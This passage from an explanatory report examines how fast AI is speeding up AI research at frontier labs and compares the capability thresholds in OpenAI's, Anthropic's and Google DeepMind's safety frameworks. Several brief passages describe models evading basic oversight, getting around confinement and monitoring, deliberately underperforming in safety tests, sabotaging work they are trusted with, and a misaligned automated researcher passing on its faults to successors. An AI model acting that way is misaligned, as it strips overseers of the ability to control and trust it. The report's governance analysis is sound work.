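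If AI multiplies the labour while the supply of chips stays fixed, effort rises only with the square root of A, so growth accelerates only if λ/2 is greater than β. At λ = 1 and β = 0.8, which previously led to an explosion, growth now slows, with each doubling taking 1.23 times as long as the last. Using the β value for chips, 0.2, still produces an explosion. The original result would return if the lab's computing power for experiments doubled whenever its software did, but adding chips requires factories and power stations that take years to build.

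A stricter assumption is that labour and chips can't replace each other at all, as with drivers and buses. Extra automated researchers would then add nothing once all the chips were in use. The square root lies between this assumption and the model without chips, and Cotra chose it for simplicity.

Cotra also works backwards, estimating how much AI must be helping researchers if a lab's models are improving twice as fast overall. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If software used to supply half of it, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast. Because of doubts about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra widens the range to two to three times. Squaring this range, to reverse the earlier square root, gives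 a four- to ninefold increase in labour. Faster progress also uses up good ideas faster, so the increase in labour needed to sustain it keeps growing, and Cotra roughly estimates it at tenfold today.

A tenfold increase means that each researcher does ten days of work in one, which is worth more than having nine extra colleagues. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold. Cotra finds the two estimates surprisingly close, but neither is very reliable, because the staff's figure is based on their impressions of their own productivity and the other depends on an assumed square root.

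METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in its review of the company's February risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research.

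OpenAI's survey is also hard to reconcile with a twelvefold gain. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Someone who got twelve times as much done should be willing to give up more than 90% of their colleagues, not 40%. The gap may exist because Anthropic's internal models are further ahead, or because its staff are counting work they would never have bothered to do by hand. People also find it hard to imagine their team without 40% of its members, so the OpenAI answer may be too low.

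### The slowest part of the work

Even with unlimited chips, the weak links that limit economic growth may also limit research. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project goes only twice as fast, because deciding what to try and interpreting the results take as long as before.

In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s).

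Making half of the research work ten times faster speeds up the whole by a factor of 1.8. Making 90% of it ten times faster gives a factor of 5.3, and making that 90% instantaneous gives 10. Automating the last few tasks therefore increases the overall speed much more than automating the first few. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced.

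The calculation assumes that the other half of the work doesn't change, but there are signs that it does. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance has fallen because coding agents now do much of the troubleshooting, and one team has ended its office hours. Researchers can also change how they work. Someone who used to think for a week about which of five designs to build can now have all five built by the afternoon, as long as there are enough chips to test them.

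Code output gives a rough test of the strict version. If non-coding work took half the time and strictly limits the rest, total code output can at most double, according to a discussion of a post by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, whose modelling some METR colleagues dispute. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that daily code per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Either AI has also sped up much of the non-coding work, or much of the extra code is worth far less than the old code. The same discussion includes a version of the second possibility, in which teams test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

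### Code, tasks and speed

Neither the share of code that AI writes nor the share of tasks it completes shows how much faster research is going, though people often quote the first as if it did. The main figures from 2026 measure quite different things.

| What it measures | Company | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Anthropic | Over 90% in September |
| Share of research work led by AI | Anthropic | 26% in August, under 1% in February |
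| Tasks of 2–4 hours completed unaided | OpenAI | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| Tasks of 4–8 hours completed unaided | OpenAI | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Agents' working time for each day of human work | OpenAI | 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August |
| Pace of improvement in models | Anthropic | About twice the earlier rate |

The share of code written by AI is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative. If an engineer spends a morning working out what a program should do and then has Claude write all of it, the figure omits the engineer's work.

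Anthropic's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's research and development work. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. These may be quite good, but a model's judgment of when a model led the work needs independent checking. At face value, the figure is halfway to the level at which Sarma and colleagues would have planners reconsider, and it had risen to 26% in six months. It doesn't measure how much faster research goes. Even if the quarter of the work that Claude leads took no time, research would go only a third faster, all else being equal.

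OpenAI's completion rates are the best public evidence of what agents can do without help. The hours given for tasks are estimates of how long a person would take. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out tasks where the outcome was uncertain. The November comparison uses an updated method. OpenAI warned, EconoTimes notes, that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase may not be due to ability alone. This could bias the figures in either direction, because researchers who trust the agents more may give them harder problems, while those who have learned their weaknesses may withhold tasks the agents are likely to fail.

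The averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. By the bottleneck calculation, the lower rate may matter more if a project needs both kinds of work.

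Spending on agents has risen even faster. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, fits the recent trend in researchers' usage. These figures measure input, and spending also rises when an agent keeps retrying a failed fix or a researcher switches to a more expensive model.

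### What METR found at Anthropic

Measuring how fast AI research is going requires measuring the models it produces. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

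The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The published part of their case depends mostly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on a single scale. Since October 2025, AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

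*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the company's faster pace. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

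The estimate is sensitive to how METR analyses the data, and reasonable alternatives give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When the evaluators included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. They suggest that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Unreleased models also matter. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, and otherwise no change in the trend.

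Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers. METR was able to disclose the removal, and it notes that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. AI seems to be speeding up Anthropic's research noticeably. The factor of two is a reasonable central guess, but the public evidence alone would also fit a considerably smaller speedup.

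Measurements of how well AI can do AI research may get worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update on METR's tests of public models, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

### How the forecasts moved

The METR estimate sharply changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of its forecasters, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. His model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. METR's figures imply a factor of about 1.7, since 80% of a 90% increase is a 72% increase. In the November update, every contributor expects a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating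 AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

Lifland and colleagues reached their forecast by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much work is automated | Late 2027 |
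| Extend the rise in productivity per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The dates are close together, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate studies would be, because most of the methods use data from one company and the February date is based on the assumption that METR's estimate is correct. When the forecasters also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, it predicted slower progress.

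The group's forecasting record over the past year is also a reason for caution. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), described full automation of coding leading to superintelligence within 2027. According to a later note on the scenario, 2027 was their most likely year at publication, and their median dates were somewhat later. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

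Some of this is what good forecasters should do when the evidence changes, but it also reflects how hard it is to connect any measurement to these milestones. The group used to rely on METR's time horizons, the length of coding task that a model can complete. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite length would. The group switched to tracking how much AI speeds up engineers. They measure the gain above normal speed, so an engineer working at 1.5 times normal speed has a gain of 0.5, and they extrapolate from the rate at which that gain doubles. By November the forecasting model's predictions were wrong again, and the group looked for the reason but could not reach a strong conclusion.

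Mowshowitz was less surprised than the forecasters, because people inside the labs had been describing this acceleration for months. That is a fair criticism, although those people also have reasons to talk up their products. A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is a possibility worth preparing for, but the forecasts are too unstable for anyone to plan around the exact year.

### How early a warning it gives

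Automating AI research is a less direct danger than an ability such as designing a pathogen, because the harm would come from what the system builds. People have until it builds something dangerous to act. A threshold based on research automation would also miss a model that could help make a bioweapon but was useless at improving AI, so it can't replace separate limits on abilities like that.

Lifland and colleagues worry most that a misaligned Superhuman AI Researcher would pass on its faults if companies used it to build its successors. People would then be relying on an untrustworthy system to make the next one trustworthy. They also think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, which would shorten any lead that a careful lab had planned to use for safety work.

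OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. Judging by its researchers' contributions, work on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any area it tracks. OpenAI attributes this to new hires, transfers and the Hugging Face incident, which shows that managers can still decide where effort goes. But METR's doubling is for well-specified tasks with a clear score, such as improving a model's benchmark results. Deciding whether a model can be trusted often has no such score. If AI helps most where success is easy to measure, it may speed up dangerous capabilities more than safety work. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

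A threshold set at full automation would come late. The bottleneck calculation implies that research could be going ten times faster while people still did a tenth of the original work. METR similarly criticized Anthropic's February report, which argued that the company's models could not fully automate research, for missing the risk from a large acceleration before that point. Some newer rules are based on acceleration instead. Cotra reads METR's figures as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the acceleration threshold in its own safety policy. Amodei has proposed a waiting period before a new model may help to build the next one.

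The company doing the research has nearly all the evidence needed to detect the acceleration. Sarma and colleagues want labs to agree now on standard measures, in a form they could share later, but expect individual companies to hold back for fear of competitors and regulators. METR's assessment shows that an outside group can gain access with a company's permission. The public received the headline number and a table describing some of the withheld information.

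## The capability thresholds written into company safety frameworks

An AI company's safety framework sets out how capable a model must become before the company has to act. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have several thresholds for separate routes to severe harm, such as helping a terrorist group make a pathogen or breaking into the systems that run a power grid. None of these thresholds is called strong AI or AGI. The frameworks also cover a model's ability to accelerate research.

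Models' capabilities develop unevenly, so it makes sense to set separate thresholds for different capabilities. Doing so also lets a company match its precautions to each danger. For example, a filter that catches questions about growing bacteria does not help contain a model that breaks out of its test environment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses five criteria to decide which abilities get a threshold. The ability must have a plausible path to causing harm, and it must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to repair. Mass unemployment would probably fail the last criterion, because it would build up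 over years and governments could repair some of it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a higher bar than OpenAI's framework. It covers "catastrophic" risks, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilization of global systems. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would be severe by OpenAI's measure but might not be catastrophic by Anthropic's.

### From a threat to a required action

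Companies derive a threshold from a threat model, a specific account of how harm could happen. For example, someone with a biology degree wants to make a known pathogen but lacks the practical skill, and an AI model guides them through the work step by step. The threshold is the capability a model would need to make that account realistic. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its Critical Capability Levels this way, as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm through one of the main foreseeable paths.

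The company then chooses safeguards that would block the path. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what users do, or restrict who gets access. It also has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a thief who copies them can remove the refusals and ignore the monitoring. Companies often describe this protection using a scale from RAND, on which higher levels mean security against more capable thieves.

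The policies differ most in what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. A company might delay the release, limit its own staff's use of the model, or stop training it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies and finds that eight of their policies, including Meta's but not xAI's, set conditions for halting development plans. But these conditions can be very narrow.

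### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI first published its safety framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. It was still using the second version's thresholds in September 2026 to assess its model Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026). The framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent.

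In biology, a model reaches High if it gives "novices", meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ranks as most dangerous. It also reaches Critical if it can use laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without people.

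In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a large scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". Zero-day exploits are attacks through flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

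For self-improvement, a model reaches High if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a sustained fivefold speed-up, with an improvement as large as that from its o1 model to o3 taking about four weeks.

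A High rating in any of these areas requires security controls that meet OpenAI's "High standard". For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company. For cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, because a model that is good at hacking might get around the systems OpenAI uses to confine and monitor it. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

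*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post, says that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, which is true of the framework's main table of thresholds. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI requires a report on misalignment safeguards for a model that is High in any category and can carry out long sequences of harmful actions without human direction. It calls such autonomy a "research category", along with abilities such as deliberately underperforming in safety tests, because it considers the threat models too immature for a formal threshold.

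The 2025 rewrite allows OpenAI to release a High model if it has sufficient safeguards. OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk", Fortune (2025) reported. The rewrite also dropped the low and medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. It moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research categories and removed persuasion because the risk did not fit OpenAI's definition of severe harm. In May 2026, however, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework for complying with new laws, and that framework covers harmful manipulation.

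### Anthropic's move away from fixed levels

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a numbered series of required protections for increasingly capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

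Version 3.0, released in February 2026, replaced that commitment. The newest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. For each threshold, it separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much stricter, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. At this level, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, which include automatic filters on conversations, controls on who can bypass the filters, and security for the model's weights.

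The higher threshold covers new weapons whose effects could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a scarce specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world. Anthropic would then extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of request, and give governments policy recommendations on the most worrying pathways. It recommends a considerably tougher standard for the industry, saying every developer should make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably misuse or steal its model. This would probably mean security at about RAND's level 4.

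Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework has no threshold for cyberattack, so no stated level of hacking ability triggers a particular protection. Anthropic's risk reports can still cover threats outside the framework's table.

For AI research, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI "dramatically accelerates" progress, which Anthropic defines as doubling the rate at which overall capabilities improve. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. If the lab normally uses three times as much computing power each year, and uses it three times as efficiently, its effective scale grows ninefold a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, not 18-fold.

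Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define precisely. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. In April, Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant a doubling of progress, but that readers could also take the phrase to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. The July version specified that the threshold isn't met if progress is constant or slowing, even if AI is making progress much faster than it would otherwise have been.

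At the research threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It promises a delay only in certain situations involving competitors.

Anthropic also has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which depends partly on how a system is used. It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and is capable enough that sabotage is plausible. A lab could therefore cross this threshold by letting an existing model train and test its successors, even if the model itself has not improved. In response, Anthropic reports on the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk.

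### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind says it published its first framework in May 2024 and new versions in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The latest, version 3.1, has one Critical Capability Level (CCL) for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, one for cyberattack and two for AI research. It also has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, the kind of risk that OpenAI removed from its own framework.

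A model reaches Google DeepMind's weapons threshold if it gives actors with low to medium resources help "resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". It reaches the cyberattack threshold if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on the same scale. Google DeepMind measures both against a world without generative AI. For both, it recommends security level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state.

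Google DeepMind gives different reasons in biology and cybersecurity for this recommendation, which may seem low for a model that could help kill a great many people. In biology, it argues that the people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. A state might well want to steal a model that is good at cyberattack, but defenders could respond with automated defences of their own, so the company thinks stronger security isn't worth the harm to innovation.

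A model meets the lower research threshold if its use has already accelerated AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the recommended security is level 3. A model meets the higher threshold if it can take over all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to make AI more capable, at about the same total cost. The recommended security is then level 4, with the qualification that the whole field must adopt it.

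When a model reaches a CCL, Google DeepMind must write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model outside Google. For the research levels, it must also write one before high-risk internal use. Further training doesn't require a safety case and depends only on security. The company can accept less security than recommended if it judges that adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

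Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for risks that are significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Under this wording, the company has to act even if the evidence is unclear.

### The thresholds side by side

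| Threshold | Security | Release and use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological weapons** | | | |
| OpenAI, High: novices can make known threats | High standard | Misuse safeguards before outside release | Continues |
| OpenAI, Critical: experts can make new threats, or no people needed | Critical standard, not yet written in 2025 | No release until risk is sufficiently low | Halt until standard is specified |
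| Anthropic, known weapons: people with basic training can make them | ASL-3 controls | ASL-3 filters and access controls | No stated limit |
| Anthropic, new weapons: model replaces rare specialists | At least ASL-3 | ASL-3 protections for more uses | No stated limit |
| Google DeepMind, CCL: more expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ | Safety case before outside release | Depends on security |
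| **Cyberattack** | | | |
| OpenAI, High: attacks at scale | High standard | Misuse safeguards before release; misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use | Continues |
| OpenAI, Critical: zero-days or new attacks on hardened systems | Critical standard, not yet written in 2025 | No release until risk is sufficiently low | Halt until standard is specified |
| Anthropic | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
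| Google DeepMind, CCL: more expected harm at severe scale | Level 2+ | Safety case before outside release | Depends on security |
| **AI research** | | | |
| OpenAI, High: an able assistant for every researcher | High standard | No specific safeguard | Continues |
| OpenAI, Critical: full automation or five times the speed | Critical standard, not yet written in 2025 | No release until risk is sufficiently low | Halt until standard is specified |
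| Anthropic: full automation or double the speed | Ambitious research into stronger security | Monitoring, alignment tests, reviewed reports | Delay only in certain situations involving rivals |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration: substantially faster progress | Level 3 | Safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use | Depends on security |
| Google DeepMind, automation: any research team | Level 4, if the whole field adopts it | Safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use | Depends on security |

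### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a lab has trained a model that can guide a science graduate through making and releasing a known pathogen. The model can also break into an ordinary company's network from start to finish. People still choose the research projects, but with the model's help, the lab's AI has improved at three times its previous rate for six months.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model would count as High in biology and cybersecurity, and probably in self-improvement. OpenAI would need security that meets its High standard, safeguards against misalignment before its staff used the model on a large scale, and safeguards against misuse before release. Training could continue, because a threefold speed-up is less than the fivefold one needed for Critical.

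Google DeepMind would probably find that the model had reached its thresholds for weapons, cyberattack and research acceleration. The research threshold has the strictest security recommendation, security level 3. The company would also need safety cases before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways, but training could continue if the security was good enough.

Anthropic would keep its ASL-3 protections because of the pathogen, and the hacking would not cross any threshold. The research speed-up would be well past the required doubling, so the model would count as "highly capable" if AI was plausibly a large part of the cause. The company's next risk report would then need a full external review if it had significant redactions. Anthropic would have to delay development only if it was clearly ahead of everyone else, or if every competitor with a comparable model had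 strong safety measures that Anthropic had yet to match.

Now suppose further training teaches the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected browsers, operating systems and industrial controllers without human help. OpenAI would have to halt further development until it had specified a Critical standard, but training could continue at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind might have to reassess the model and strengthen its safeguards, but it has no higher cyber level for the model to reach. At Anthropic, the new skill would still not cross any cyber threshold.

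The example does not show that OpenAI is the most cautious company overall. At three times the old speed, OpenAI's model would still be at the High level for self-improvement, which by itself requires only better security. Google DeepMind would already need a safety case, and Anthropic would be planning its most extensive monitoring. OpenAI's numerical test for Critical, a fivefold speed-up, would also come very late. By Anthropic's example of a normal year, progress at that speed would multiply effective scale by 9⁵, or about 59,000, in one year.

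### Where careful readers could disagree

Several thresholds compare the model with people. OpenAI's "mid-career research engineer assistant" is easy to picture, but it isn't clear how to establish that a model has the same effect. In OpenAI's November survey, the median researcher was willing to lose 40% of the team to keep coding agents, which implies that the agents are worth two extra colleagues for every three people who stay. This could mean that the threshold hasn't been crossed, because two colleagues for three people is less than an assistant each, or that it has, because those colleagues are researchers, who are worth more than assistants.

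Google DeepMind's phrase "any team of researchers" can be read in two ways. It could mean that a model must be able to automate every team, even the hardest to automate, which would be close to full automation of research. It could also mean that automating one team is enough, in which case a model that could do the work of a small group with unusually routine tasks could trigger the company's highest security recommendation. The first reading is more natural, given that the stated concern is a rapid advance to much stronger AI.

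The two companies' thresholds also differ on cost. A model that did the work of Anthropic's whole research staff for three times the price would meet Anthropic's threshold. An equivalent model probably would not meet Google DeepMind's, which requires roughly comparable costs.

Thresholds based on a speed-up are less precise than they sound, because they depend on the baseline chosen for comparison. METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which Cotra reads as crossing the company's research threshold. Anthropic's wording supports that reading, since the company only has to "observe or expect" a doubling and find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. But the wording also requires the doubling to be measured against the fastest progress achieved without significant help from AI over at least three earlier generations of models. METR compared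 the new rate with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. A sceptic could say that the proper baseline is the fastest stretch before then, and that METR's central figure was 1.9 rather than 2.

Another difficulty with Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is that a model meets it only after someone has used the model to accelerate progress. If the company trained a model that could triple the speed of research but left it unused, the model would not have crossed the threshold, even though someone who stole it could start using it immediately.

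Other thresholds are defined by a harm, such as "additional expected harm at severe scale." This phrase could refer to the average harm across possible outcomes. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 0.1% to 0.4%, it would add 3,000 expected deaths a year, which is severe if thousands of deaths are enough. The phrase could also be read as requiring a realistic scenario in which the model helps a particular kind of attacker succeed. Someone who reads it this way might see a rise of 0.3 percentage points as too speculative, and would be less likely to act on a small chance of an enormous disaster.

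OpenAI's instruction to halt is vague about when work may resume. Taken literally, the halt ends when the company has *specified* adequate safeguards, so writing a standard would be enough. But other parts of the framework require a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so OpenAI would also have to put the standard into practice. The scope of "further development" is less clear. It could mean all work on the model, only training that makes it more capable, or work on its successors too. This became a practical question in August 2026, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities.

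### What rivals can change

All three companies take their competitors' actions into account, in different ways. OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the release, judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune described the clause more broadly, as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

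Rivals can also affect the decision less conspicuously. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who review these cases, also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. This factor involves no public announcement. People could disagree about whether a decision to accept weaker safeguards fell under the clause on rivals or was an ordinary judgment about baseline risk.

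Google DeepMind also considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker protections. If they do, it reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk.

That reasoning can be correct for each company and still produce a bad result for everyone. Suppose each of five models would give an attacker an independent 50% chance of getting the help they need. The first release raises the attacker's chance from zero to 50%. The fifth raises it only from about 94% to 97%. Its developer could truthfully say it had added three percentage points, even though the five releases together had made it almost certain that the attacker would get the help.

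OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds use a world without generative AI. If companies instead compared each model only with the one before, ten successive models could each make an attacker 10% more effective, or about 2.6 times as effective in total, without any one of them seeming to matter much. A fixed baseline makes the total increase visible. But a company returns to a moving baseline if it takes into account other models already on the market when deciding what safeguards to apply.

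Anthropic's commitments, by contrast, require more of the company when its rivals are behind or careful. They apply to models that have crossed the AI research threshold. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their protections.

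This leaves out a situation in which at least one capable rival is close behind and careless. Yet Anthropic gives nearly the same situation as its reason for the rewrite, and considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments don't cover, but it doesn't promise to. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. "Clear evidence" about several secretive companies' unreleased models would be hard to get, so even the promised delays might rarely apply.

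### Why the companies want flexibility

Anthropic's main reason is that one company can't control the total risk. If it stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. This familiar objection is serious, but it is a weaker reason for loosening protections that cause little delay, such as a filter on requests for pathogen recipes, and Anthropic has kept those in its unconditional plans.

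The companies also found that detailed rules written in advance could be wrong. Anthropic's original policy required a full round of testing every three months, which led its teams to put frequency ahead of quality. In the first year, one round finished three days late because staff were improving their methods. The company extended the interval to six months. It now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid", and would rather specify what a developer must be able to argue and which attackers the argument must cover. Google DeepMind similarly waits until a model reaches a threshold to choose some safeguards, because it can't always predict which ones will suit models beyond the current frontier.

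Revisions have made the policies both more precise and more permissive. Anthropic's changes to its research threshold removed ambiguities, and Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels cover risks that its earlier framework would have left until later. In May 2025, though, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop. It gave the reasonable explanation that someone seeking help with a weapon would be more likely to trick the released model than to steal its weights. But a company that can change a standard shortly before having to meet it may be tempted to choose one it already meets.

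The companies differ in who decides whether to use the flexibility. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on comparisons with rivals, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the company for relying on its own judgment with little external accountability.

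OpenAI may soon change the form of its requirements. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would revise its framework to cover training and deployment together. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Under such a rule, a lab would need evidence of safety whether or not its model had crossed a threshold. It would then be hard to agree on what evidence is good enough. Anthropic, which already prefers arguments to fixed lists, warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's."

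## How a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold

Companies can't test most of their thresholds directly. To find out whether a model helps beginners make a pathogen, a company would have to let beginners try to make one. Instead it sets a safer task and argues from the result. The argument usually has five steps:

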